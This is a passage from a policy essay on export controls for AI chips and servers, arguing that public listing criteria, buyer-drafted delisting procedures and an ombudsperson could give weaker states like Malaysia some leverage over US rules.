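Published criteria also bind the states that write them. Powerful states may choose criteria that suit them today, but they can't foresee every country that will later meet them. If BIS stated publicly that it lists countries whose customs officers don't inspect outgoing servers, Malaysia could start inspecting them and demand to be taken off the list. It could also ask why BIS hadn't listed another country that inspected fewer servers.

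Weaker states could also write part of the rules. O'Keefe's plan would let recipients lead on benefits, but that alone would leave the restrictions to the suppliers. Buyers could draft the procedure for getting off a list, since they have most often looked for one without finding it. Suppliers would still decide which chips were dangerous, because their technical knowledge gives them a better claim to that decision.

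None of these designs removes the advantage of owning the technology. The United States could accept an ombudsperson this year and abolish the office next year, and a majority of buyers could do little about it. The buyers would at least have a public promise to hold the United States to. Allies that had helped appoint the ombudsperson might also object, and their objections would carry more weight than Malaysia's.
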